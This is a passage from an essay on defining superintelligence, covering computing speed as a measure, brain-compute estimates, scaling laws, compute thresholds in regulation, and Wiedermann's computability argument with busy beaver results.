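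Beating the experts is only one of six requirements. The others include scoring at least 0.9 out of 1 for economic output under common price limits, and continuing to find new tools and self-improve. In at least 80% of the task families, the system's rate of improvement per unit of resources must not fall, and in the rest it may fall only slightly. The paper measures improvement on a scale that accounts for progress getting harder near a perfect score. On one version of this scale, a system meets the improvement requirement if each additional million dollars halves its shortfall from a perfect score.

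These requirements exclude some clear cases of superintelligence, such as a system that could cure most diseases but cost more than the price limit. They also exclude a system that far surpassed every human organisation but had stopped improving, perhaps because it was close to the best possible performance. Self-improvement may be a likely route to superintelligence, but it seems a mistake to make it part of the definition, because a system's current abilities don't depend on whether it will improve later.

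The paper also offers a proof that a less capable system, which it calls "baby AGI", will become superintelligent after using a finite amount of resources. The proof assumes, among other things, that the system's lead over the experts in each family keeps growing by at least some minimum amount per unit of resources until it reaches the threshold. Any quantity that grows like this will eventually reach a fixed threshold. The proof doesn't establish whether a real system's lead would keep growing, which is the difficult question.

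## Computing speed as a measure of intelligence

Computing speed is much easier to measure than general ability. Chip makers publish it in operations per second, and nobody has to invent tasks or test people. If faster computers were reliably more intelligent, we could define a superintelligence as a machine above a certain speed.

The usual argument for measuring intelligence by computing speed assumes that thinking is a kind of computation and that matching a human brain takes a certain number of operations per second. A computer that fast could do whatever a person can, given the right program. One a thousand times faster could do it in a thousandth of the time, which would arguably make it a speed superintelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec held that growth in computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines develop (*Power and Presence*, 1998). In *When will computer hardware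 match the human brain?* (1998), he added that AI programs tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster hardware.

### Estimates of the brain's speed

Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10¹³.

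Bostrom's 1998 paper also gave a higher figure, based on the signals that pass between neurons. It multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, to get roughly 10¹⁷. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶.

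Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- **Modelling the brain's mechanisms.** If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's connections each second, and each takes 1 to 100 operations to model, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.
- **Scaling up from one part.** This is Moravec's method. Carlsmith applied it to the visual cortex as well as the retina, but gave the results less weight because other parts of the brain may work differently.
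- **Energy.** By a principle of the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, this is an upper limit.
- **Communication.** The amount of information that parts of the brain exchange is also evidence of how much they compute. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly.

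Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. These are estimates of what would be sufficient, but the most efficient program might work nothing like a brain and need far less.

We can compare the estimates with the speeds of two machines. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ on 64-bit numbers in a standard test in November 2024.

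| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | One B200 | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 20 times as fast | 17,000 times |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | Twice as fast | 1,700 times |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | A tenth | 85 times |
| Bostrom, higher figure | 10¹⁷ | A fiftieth | 17 times |
| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10²¹ | 1/500,000 | About 1/600 |

Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would have the hardware needed to match the human brain in the 2020s. By his own estimate of the speed required, he was about right. In 2020, according to Carlsmith, a chip costing around $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ operations per second.

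But the hardware passed these estimates without becoming intelligent. A B200's speed is much the same whether it runs a leading language model, a chess program or a weather forecast, but what it can do depends almost entirely on the program. A definition based on speed would give all three the same score, so it fails the test of fit with clear cases.

This measure is also more arbitrary than we might expect, because we have to decide which operations to count. A B200 performs only about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second on 64-bit numbers, less than Moravec's estimate for the brain, but about 9 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers, well above Carlsmith's best guess. Carlsmith adds that a computer needs enough memory and has to move data fast enough, or its processors will sit idle.

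Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised that software was a separate problem. In machine learning, training a program takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition program that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer fast enough to run a human-level program could therefore be much too slow to train one.

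### Lookup tables and brute force

Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine performs almost no computation, because it only looks up replies that its programmers wrote in advance. Suppose conversations last 100 words and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000. That gives 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the replies are stored in a tree, the machine follows one branch for each word so far, so it reaches its reply in at most 100 steps. A home computer from 1980 could do this easily if it had enough memory to hold the tree.

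No computer could store all the replies that Block's imagined machine would need, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Carlsmith sets such machines aside by assuming that memory isn't unrealistically abundant. The programmers would also have to work out all the replies in advance, which would take far more thinking than any conversation. So Block's example shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically require much computing at the time it occurs, but it doesn't show that we could do without the computing altogether.

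A small version of Block's machine exists for chess. Programmers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position with seven or fewer pieces on the board and stored the results in tables. A program that consults these tables plays such endings perfectly with hardly any calculation, so its speed doesn't measure how well it plays.

Cases where a great deal of computing achieves very little are even easier to find. A child can see that 21 pigeons can't fit into 20 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. A brute-force program that tried every way of assigning pigeons to holes would have to check 20²¹, or about 2 × 10²⁷, arrangements. If the supercomputer El Capitan checked one arrangement per operation, it would take about 39 years to reach the same answer.

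### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. A speed explosion could happen if a team of digital engineers needed two years of their own time to design a computer twice as fast as the one they run on, then moved onto each new computer and started again. The first doubling would take two years by our clocks, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, and the total would never exceed four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point, and Genewein and colleagues expect growth in real systems to level off long before it became infinite.

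The engineers in this example never become more intelligent. In an intelligence explosion, each generation would have to design a better mind, not just run the same mind faster.

Hutter imagines digital minds living in a virtual world that they keep improving. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, the only change these "insiders" might notice as they approached the singularity is that the physical world outside seemed to slow down enormously. If everything in their world sped up by the same factor, including their clocks and their neighbours, they could not detect the change from within. People outside would see the insiders produce a century of work in a year, then in a week, then in an hour.

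Whether a speed explosion produces superintelligence depends on whether we compare results per year on our clocks or per year of the insiders' own thinking, as with the human mind that runs a million times faster. The two kinds of explosion could also reinforce each other, since fast engineers have more time to invent a better mind. But evidence that computers will get faster isn't by itself evidence that a better mind can be invented.

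### How much speed helps with hard problems

The benefit of extra speed depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a safe has n switches, each either up or down, and only one of the 2ⁿ settings opens it. If a computer can open safes with 60 switches in a day, a computer a million times faster can open safes with about 80 in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

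| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Effect of a million-fold speed-up on the largest n we can handle |
|---|---|
| n | Multiplies it by a million |
| n² | Multiplies it by 1,000 |
| n³ | Multiplies it by 100 |
| 2ⁿ | Adds about 20 |

A better algorithm can save far more time than a faster computer. In the Subset Sum problem, the task is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list of n add up to a given target. Trying every selection takes about 2ⁿ steps. Instead, we can split the list in half, compute every possible sum for each half, and look for a pair of sums, one from each half, that adds up to the target. Each half has only 2^(n/2) selections. With 80 numbers, this reduces the work from about 10²⁴ steps to something like 10¹², plus sorting. Trying every selection on a computer a million times faster would still take as long as 10¹⁸ steps on the original computer. The better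 algorithm's advantage also grows as the list gets longer.

For many years computer scientists suspected that better algorithms could help only so much with some problems. The standard example is 3-SAT, which has n yes-or-no variables, such as whether to invite each of n people, and a list of conditions. Each condition offers three options, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or don't invite Carla", and the problem is to find out whether any guest list satisfies every condition. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If c were 0.1, for example, and an algorithm already matched this limit, a million-fold speed-up would let it handle at most about 200 more variables in the same time.

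In October 2026, AI proved the hypothesis false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps of roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

where C is a constant. What matters is the amount that each variable adds to the exponent. If we ignore C and use logarithms to base 2, this is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It eventually falls below any fixed c, so on large enough problems the new algorithm saves more than any fixed increase in speed could.

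These problems are too large to matter in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the paper's own settings that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for Subset Sum, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Splitting the list in half is therefore a better example of what an improved algorithm can do on a real computer.

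How AI found the refutation is also relevant. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a similar algorithm with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). The model used a lot of computing, but to reason about the problem rather than to search through guest lists.

### What more computing has done for AI

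Extra computing has been one of the most reliable ways to improve AI. The main evidence comes from scaling laws, which relate the computing used in training to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that

loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

when the size of the model and the amount of data grow in step. Ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 11%, and a million times as much halves it. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over a limited range, although simple versions sometimes break down.

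They also estimate how quickly "effective compute" is growing. Each year, better chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If this continued for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. They are much less sure how that would affect capabilities, which might grow steadily, exponentially or somewhere in between.

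However, effective compute differs from computing speed. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 45% of the growth in this estimate and better chips for about 17%. To measure the contribution of algorithms, researchers choose a level of performance and see how much less computing better algorithms need to reach it. Calculating effective compute therefore requires some other measure of ability, so effective compute can't serve as the definition of intelligence.

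Even so, *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the increase in computing contributed more to overall performance than better algorithms did, although algorithms had improved much faster than chips.

Models also do better when they use more computing to answer a question. When o3 used 172 times as much computing on ARC-AGI-1, it got roughly half as many puzzles wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*). This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but also with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises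 tasks and gets rewards for success. The timing alone doesn't show how much of the change came from longer reasoning and how much from better training.

Recent figures for loss show how hard it is to infer ability from any one of these quantities. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of perplexity, which is loss on a different scale. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in predicting text is key to understanding progress in AI, because most other methods harness intelligence that comes from training models to predict text.

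Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for the evaluation organisation METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the 2020 scaling law, steady growth in computing should have produced smaller and smaller falls. Either computing began to grow much faster or the methods improved.

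Both may have happened. A comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. That would explain the timing without any lasting acceleration, though the comment presents this only as a possibility.

Measured abilities did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break in their trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output. A model that predicts text better may gain less from thinking at length.

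Ability can also rise while loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses after the first stage of training, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which the loss figure leaves out (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models anyone can download, scores on Epoch AI's index at constant perplexity still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%).

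### Compute thresholds in regulation

Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they can better understand and monitor them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but note that developers could game it. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". The model would treat every word containing a "Z" as nearly impossible, so its perplexity on ordinary text could be high enough to stay within the limit.

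Regulators have mostly used the total amount of computing rather than its speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. One B200 running at full speed would take about 158 years to perform that many operations, while 10,000 of them at 40% of full speed would take about two weeks.

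The total computing used to train a model has practical advantages for a regulator. Developers have to plan and pay for their computing, so they can estimate the total before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The total is also a single number that applies to every developer, whereas companies could argue about which benchmarks to use. In line with the scaling laws, models that took far more computing to train have usually been more capable.

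The Act treats the number as evidence, though, not as a definition. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Regulators need this flexibility because the threshold corresponds to different abilities over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that would have taken 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 takes only about 10²⁴ two years later, so it falls below the threshold with the same abilities. The total also leaves out the computing a model uses to reason about a user's question.

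A regulator can deal with this by lowering the threshold. For a definition of superintelligence, the same change would be a serious fault, because two systems with identical abilities could fall on opposite sides of the threshold only because one was trained less efficiently.

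## Wiedermann's argument from computability

Extra speed doesn't change which problems a computer can solve given unlimited time. In *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence*, published in the journal *Cognitive Computation* in 2012, Jiří Wiedermann relied on limits of this kind to argue that machines will never become superintelligent. He compared minds and machines by computability class, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

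1. Thinking is a kind of computation, so any finite thinker, human or artificial, is equivalent to a machine with a finite number of states.
2. Thinkers that keep growing and changing can in theory solve problems that no Turing machine can. They form an endless series of levels, each able to solve more problems than the one below.
3. Human intelligence lies at or below one particular level.
4. Growth in computing power, however fast, can't overcome the hardest problems at that level, so machines won't get past it.

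### Finite machines and evolving ones

A finite transducer has a fixed set of states. Whenever it receives an input, it produces an output and may change state, following a fixed table. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push then lets one person through and locks it again.

Wiedermann argues that brains are finite transducers too, because a finite object can be arranged in only a finite number of ways. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can store at most about 10³¹ bits. A brain's mass and volume are not much greater, so it has an enormous but finite number of possible states.

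A finite number of states limits how well a machine can deal with long inputs. Suppose it has to check that a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones. It can keep count only by being in a different state for each number, so a machine with 1,000 states will get some inputs wrong if there can be 1,000 or more opening brackets.

Humanity as a whole, though, keeps growing as people have children, write books and build telescopes. To model this, Wiedermann uses an evolving automaton, an infinite sequence of transducers with a schedule for when each hands over to the next. Each transducer keeps some of its predecessor's states, which represents knowledge passing from one generation to another. Evolution and historical accidents don't obviously follow a program, so the model allows sequences that no program can generate, and all its extra power comes from allowing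 them.

### Advice

Wiedermann and the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen had proved that evolving automata can do exactly what interactive Turing machines with advice can do. Interactive machines keep receiving new inputs, which may depend on earlier outputs. Advice is an extra string of symbols that the machine is given without having to compute it. The string can depend on the input's length but not on its contents.

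With the right advice, a machine could solve the halting problem. There are only finitely many programs of 20 bits, so among those that eventually stop, one takes the longest. Suppose it takes a million steps. A machine that receives this number as advice can run any 20-bit program for a million steps, and if the program is still running after that, it will never stop. With the right number for every length, the machine could decide whether any program stops. The advice can be short, because it can consist of the slowest program of that length that stops, which the machine can run to find the time limit.

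This doesn't contradict Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem. The list of correct numbers exists because each number has a definite value, but no program can produce the whole list. Wiedermann concedes that this is a serious limitation. His proof shows only that suitable advice exists, and he knows of no realistic way to obtain it, so nobody could use this power to solve a particular uncomputable problem.

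It is also unclear why a real mind would ever receive such advice. Wiedermann is right that evolution and conversation are unpredictable, but unpredictable information isn't necessarily useful. An infinite series of coin tosses is almost certain to be uncomputable, yet in 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that giving a Turing machine a fair coin doesn't let it reliably solve any problem it couldn't solve without one. The environment would have to supply the correct halting numbers, and we'd have no general way to check them.

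Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, make a weaker claim. They show that a lineage of language models, in which each model eventually gives way to a more capable one, is equivalent to a Turing machine with advice, and they call its power "super-Turing". By this they mean that a Turing machine without advice can't simulate every such lineage, not that a lineage can solve undecidable problems.

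The endless series of levels comes from varying the amount of advice. There are eight possible inputs of three bits, so an eight-bit string such as 01101000 can hold the answer to a yes-or-no question about each of them. In general, 2ⁿ bits of advice can hold the answers for every input of n bits. With that much advice, a machine can solve any yes-or-no problem, and with less it can solve fewer.

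*On Super-Turing Computing Power and Hierarchies of Artificial General Intelligence Systems* (Wiedermann, 2010) described an infinite hierarchy of AGI systems based on this model. In the 2012 paper, Wiedermann places human intelligence at some of the levels, with infinitely many above it. However, these don't seem to be levels of intelligence. A machine that reads every answer from its advice is equivalent to Ned Block's lookup table. A system higher in the hierarchy has been given more information, but it isn't necessarily better at working things out.

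### The arithmetical hierarchy

Wiedermann uses the arithmetical hierarchy to say where humans belong. The hierarchy sorts problems by their logical form. Each problem has a core, P, that a program can check in finite time. A problem's level depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of P.

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | P | Does this program stop within a million steps? |
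| Σ₁ | There is an x such that P(x) | Does this program ever stop on this input? |
| Π₁ | For every x, P(x) | Does this program run forever on this input? |
| Σ₂ | There is an x such that, for every y, P(x, y) | Is there an input on which this program runs forever? |
| Π₂ | For every x there is a y such that P(x, y) | Does this program stop on every input? |
| Σ₃ | There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that P(x, y, z) | Does this program stop on every input beyond some point? |

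In the Σ₂ example, x is an input, y is a number of steps, and P(x, y) means that the program hasn't stopped on x after y steps.

If the answer to a Σ₁ question is yes, we can confirm it by running the program until it stops, but if the answer is no, we could wait forever. With a Σ₂ question, waiting may not confirm either answer, because even if we try an input on which the program runs forever, running it can't prove that it never stops. With a device that answered halting questions, we could check one input after another and eventually confirm a yes, but if the answer was no, the search would never end.

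Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also describe the Σ₂ level using a red-green Turing machine, an ordinary Turing machine with no halting state, in which every state is either red or green. The machine gives the answer yes if, from some point on, it is always green. They proved that these machines recognise exactly the Σ₂ problems.

For example, a red-green machine can deal with whether any input makes a program run forever. It starts with the first input and simulates the program on it, staying green while the program runs. If the program stops, the machine turns red for a moment and moves on to the next input. If the program never stops on some input, the machine eventually reaches that input and stays green from then on. Otherwise, it keeps turning red.

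The machine reaches the correct answer "in the limit", but someone watching can't tell when the colour has changed for the last time. Even a machine that has been green for a thousand years may turn red tomorrow.

### Human intelligence and Σ₂

The crucial step in the argument is Wiedermann's Thesis 4, that the computational power of human-level intelligence is at most Σ₂. He presents this as a thesis because nobody can prove it without a formal definition of human intelligence. He supports it partly by analogy. Someone working on a difficult problem may alternate between thinking the answer is yes and thinking it is no, much as a red-green machine switches colours.

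The analogy doesn't distinguish people from computers. A red-green machine is an ordinary Turing machine with coloured states, so any computer with enough memory could run one. If changing one's mind indefinitely is enough to reach Σ₂, computers can reach it too.

Wiedermann also relies on the physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. Suppose program A captures every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. We give A a program and an input, and A stops only if the program runs forever on that input. Penrose's argument then goes as follows:

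1. We write a program K that takes the text of any program and runs A to find out whether that program runs forever when given its own text.
2. We give K its own text. K now runs A on the question of whether K runs forever on this very input.
3. If A stopped, K would stop too, because running A is all that K does. But A stops only if K runs forever, so A can't stop.
4. K therefore runs forever. We have just established this, but A can't, so A doesn't capture all our methods after all.

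The usual objection is that the last step assumes A never makes a mistake. The argument shows only that if A is reliable, then K runs forever, and a computer could prove that too. If A captured all our methods, it would probably be far too complicated for us to check. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to a similar argument in 1960. Our methods may also be unreliable. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

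Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument depends on what they could establish in principle. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he also gave a version of the argument in which nobody has to check the program. If I discovered that I was program A, I would conclude that A was reliable, because I trust my own reasoning. I could then use this conclusion to establish something that A can't, so I can't be A.

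Chalmers responded in 1995 that the argument wrongly assumes we can be certain of our own reliability. This assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are computers, so the contradiction doesn't show that I am not A. Penrose answered that we need to trust only our conclusions about Π₁ questions, such as whether a particular computation runs forever, and that this more limited trust isn't contradictory. Most logicians who have written about Penrose's argument still reject it.

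Even if Penrose is right, his argument doesn't support a limit at Σ₂. If we gave A and K access to a device that answers every ordinary halting question, the same four steps would show that human understanding goes beyond that device too, and beyond the next one up. Penrose noticed this himself. Because the argument can be repeated this way, it can't show where human ability ends.

Wiedermann's own account of mathematical discovery is more plausible than Penrose's and doesn't require uncomputable powers. He suggests that mathematicians search for proofs by adapting and combining known results, and that this search may take generations. Such a proof settles one problem without providing a method for all the others. His account would explain why several people sometimes find the same proof at about the same time, once the results it builds on are known.

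A recent example shows how one halting question can be settled without a general method. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state Turing machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter on such research, lists it among the month's results. Running the machine could never have shown that the hypothesis is true. But in November, as The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) reported, AI helped to prove it. We therefore know that Shunia's machine runs forever, and neither the people nor the computers needed super-Turing power to find this out.

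### Busy beavers

Wiedermann's argument ends with a reply to Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential growth in computing power to take machines far beyond human intelligence. Wiedermann gives the busy beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, as an example of a problem that such growth can't overcome.

S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before it stops, if it starts on a tape of zeros. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. S(n) works like halting advice, because an n-state machine that is still running after S(n) steps will run forever. So no program can compute S(n) for every n.

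For the same reason, S(n) eventually grows faster than any function a program can compute, including any exponential function. If some computable function always stayed above S(n), we could use it as the time limit instead and solve the halting problem. Wiedermann cites a lower bound from 1964 for machines with an even number of states. For ten states, the bound is a tower of powers, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

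When Wiedermann wrote, mathematicians had proved the values only up to four states. For five states, the longest known run that stopped was 47,176,870 steps, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found in 1989. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. This was the first new busy beaver value proved in over 40 years.

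A five-state machine has ten entries in its table, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry can be "stop" or one of 20 instructions, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, possible tables. Many of these are the same machine with the states renamed, or differ only in entries that the machine never uses. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789 machines, and the proof determines whether each one stops. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole proof. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the proof now also has a Lean version, most of which Marcelo Fornet translated using Claude.

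The value for six states is still unknown. Wiedermann gave a lower bound of 10²⁸⁷⁹, which was already out of date in 2012, since Pavel Kropitz had found a machine in 2010 that ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. The current record, from June 2025, is far too large to write in the usual way. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives it as more than

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8

where 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each one the power of the ten below it. To get to the record, we build a second tower with as many tens as the value of the first, and then a third with as many tens as the value of the second. With only six states, this is already far larger than the bound Wiedermann cited for ten.

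On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent ones once. One of them, Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. It stops if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will almost certainly never stop. Nobody knows how to prove this, because the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd.

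These results support Wiedermann's claim about computing speed. A faster computer could not have found the five-state value just by running the machines, because many were still running after 47,176,870 steps, and only a proof could show that they would never stop. Primiero, in *Algorithmic iteration for computational intelligence*, summarises the argument as showing that not even a superintelligence could solve such problems. This is true if solving them means computing S(n) for every n.

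However, the results don't rule out a superintelligence that is better at these problems than we are. Researchers found the fifth value by inventing ways to prove that machines run forever, and a more intelligent system might invent better ones. AI already seems to be helping. The number of undecided six-state machines fell from 964 to 608 between 8 September and 30 October 2026, and the September newsletter attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers. A system that settled the six-state value and then the seven-state value would have far surpassed human mathematicians in this subject, even though S(n) would remain uncomputable.

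The newsletter also reports that someone used GPT-6 Astra to construct a machine with 256 states for which the standard axioms of set theory aren't enough to prove whether it stops. If so, no one who relies only on those axioms can prove the value of S(256). A superintelligence could consider new axioms, as people can, but it would have no infallible way to tell which ones to accept.

The step from Σ₂ to a limit on machines has another gap. Thesis 4 sets only an upper limit for humans, and they may fall short of it. If humans can do only what Turing machines can, as most computer scientists believe, then a machine that solved the halting problem would be well above the human level without going beyond Σ₂.

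### Solving what humans can't

We can reach Wiedermann's conclusion more simply, without evolving automata, advice or Σ₂. A person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computer program by hand. So if a superintelligence is a computer program, it can't solve any problem that such a person couldn't. If Penrose is right and people can also do things no computer can, the machine is even further from surpassing them.

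The argument's conclusion depends on the phrase "in principle". An AI chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second does as much in one second as a person working by hand at one operation per second could do in about 63 million years. Even if humans could do the same work in principle, it doesn't follow that they could do it in a lifetime.

Wiedermann's human baseline is also very generous. He counts people and their equipment, such as an astronomer and the Hubble telescope, as a single cognitive system. The equipment can be hypothetical, as long as it wouldn't break any law of nature. No machine could surpass this baseline, because the baseline includes people using that machine. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem with their 2010 cutoff.

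Wiedermann also gives "superintelligence" a much narrower meaning as his argument proceeds. He first counts any level above human intelligence as superintelligence. But he measures levels by which problems a system can solve at all, so his conclusion rules out only machines that solve problems "the human mind cannot deal with, not even in principle". He expects future machines to solve human-solvable problems "substantially faster and more reliably than humans".

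That would satisfy most definitions in use. A machine that did nearly everything we do, much faster and with far fewer mistakes, would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, as Bostrom's 2014 definition requires. If it also got the right answer much more often than the most intelligent human, it would probably meet Chalmers's definition of AI+. So despite its title, Wiedermann's paper is compatible with superintelligence as most writers understand it.

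### Computability class as a measure

Computability class has two advantages as a measure of intelligence. It is exact, and unlike the Legg-Hutter score it doesn't depend on the choice of reference machine, because all universal machines can solve the same problems.

But computability class doesn't capture clear differences in ability. A novice and a grandmaster are in the same class, and so are a child who has just learned to follow written instructions and the best mathematician alive. Chess doesn't separate any of them by class, because a big enough table could list the best move in each of its finitely many positions. The same is true of any exam with a limited number of possible questions. Almost everything we would want a superintelligence to do is computable, and on computable problems the differences that matter are in speed, accuracy and the ability to find a good method.

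Wiedermann and van Leeuwen show that a fixed language model is equivalent to a finite transducer, which puts it in the same computational class as a turnstile. They find this "a bit paradoxical" and suggest it explains why language models were poor at simple arithmetic, logic and planning. Models have since become much better at all three, yet any fixed model still has a finite number of states.

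Counting a machine's possible states wouldn't measure its intelligence. A language model has vastly more of them than a turnstile, but so does a one-terabyte hard drive, which can store any of 2^(8 × 10¹²) different patterns and can't do anything with them.

A small change in equipment can also greatly change a system's computational class. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed that an unchanged language model can simulate a universal Turing machine if it has unlimited external memory. The added memory moves the model from the class of finite-state machines, which includes turnstiles, to the class of universal computers, but it would not improve the model's answers to most ordinary questions.

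We also couldn't test whether a system belonged to a class above Turing machines. If a sealed box correctly answered a million halting questions, it might contain only a lookup table or a very good theorem prover. We couldn't check all its answers either, because we'd need our own proof whenever the answer was that a program would run forever.

Wiedermann mentions using a black hole as one possible way to reach a higher class. Some solutions to Einstein's equations allow an observer to receive, within a finite time by the observer's own clock, every signal that a computer sends over an infinite time by its own clock. The computer would run a program and send a signal if the program stopped. If no signal had arrived by a certain moment, the observer would know that the program never stops. There is no evidence that anyone could build such a device, and if someone did, both people and machines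 could use it.

Unless something like this is possible, the limits of computation apply to every superintelligence. None could determine for every program whether that program stops, compute S(n) for every n, or find the shortest program for every string, and none could be AIXI. A definition that required a superintelligence to solve every precisely stated problem would therefore exclude every machine we know how to build, even one that far surpassed us.

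## Definitions by effect, and definitions in law

We could also define superintelligence by what a system can bring about, rather than by how it thinks or which problems it could solve in principle. This definition is close to what people worry about, because a system that could reliably cause almost any outcome it aimed for would matter enormously even if nobody agreed on how intelligent it was.

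### Optimisation power

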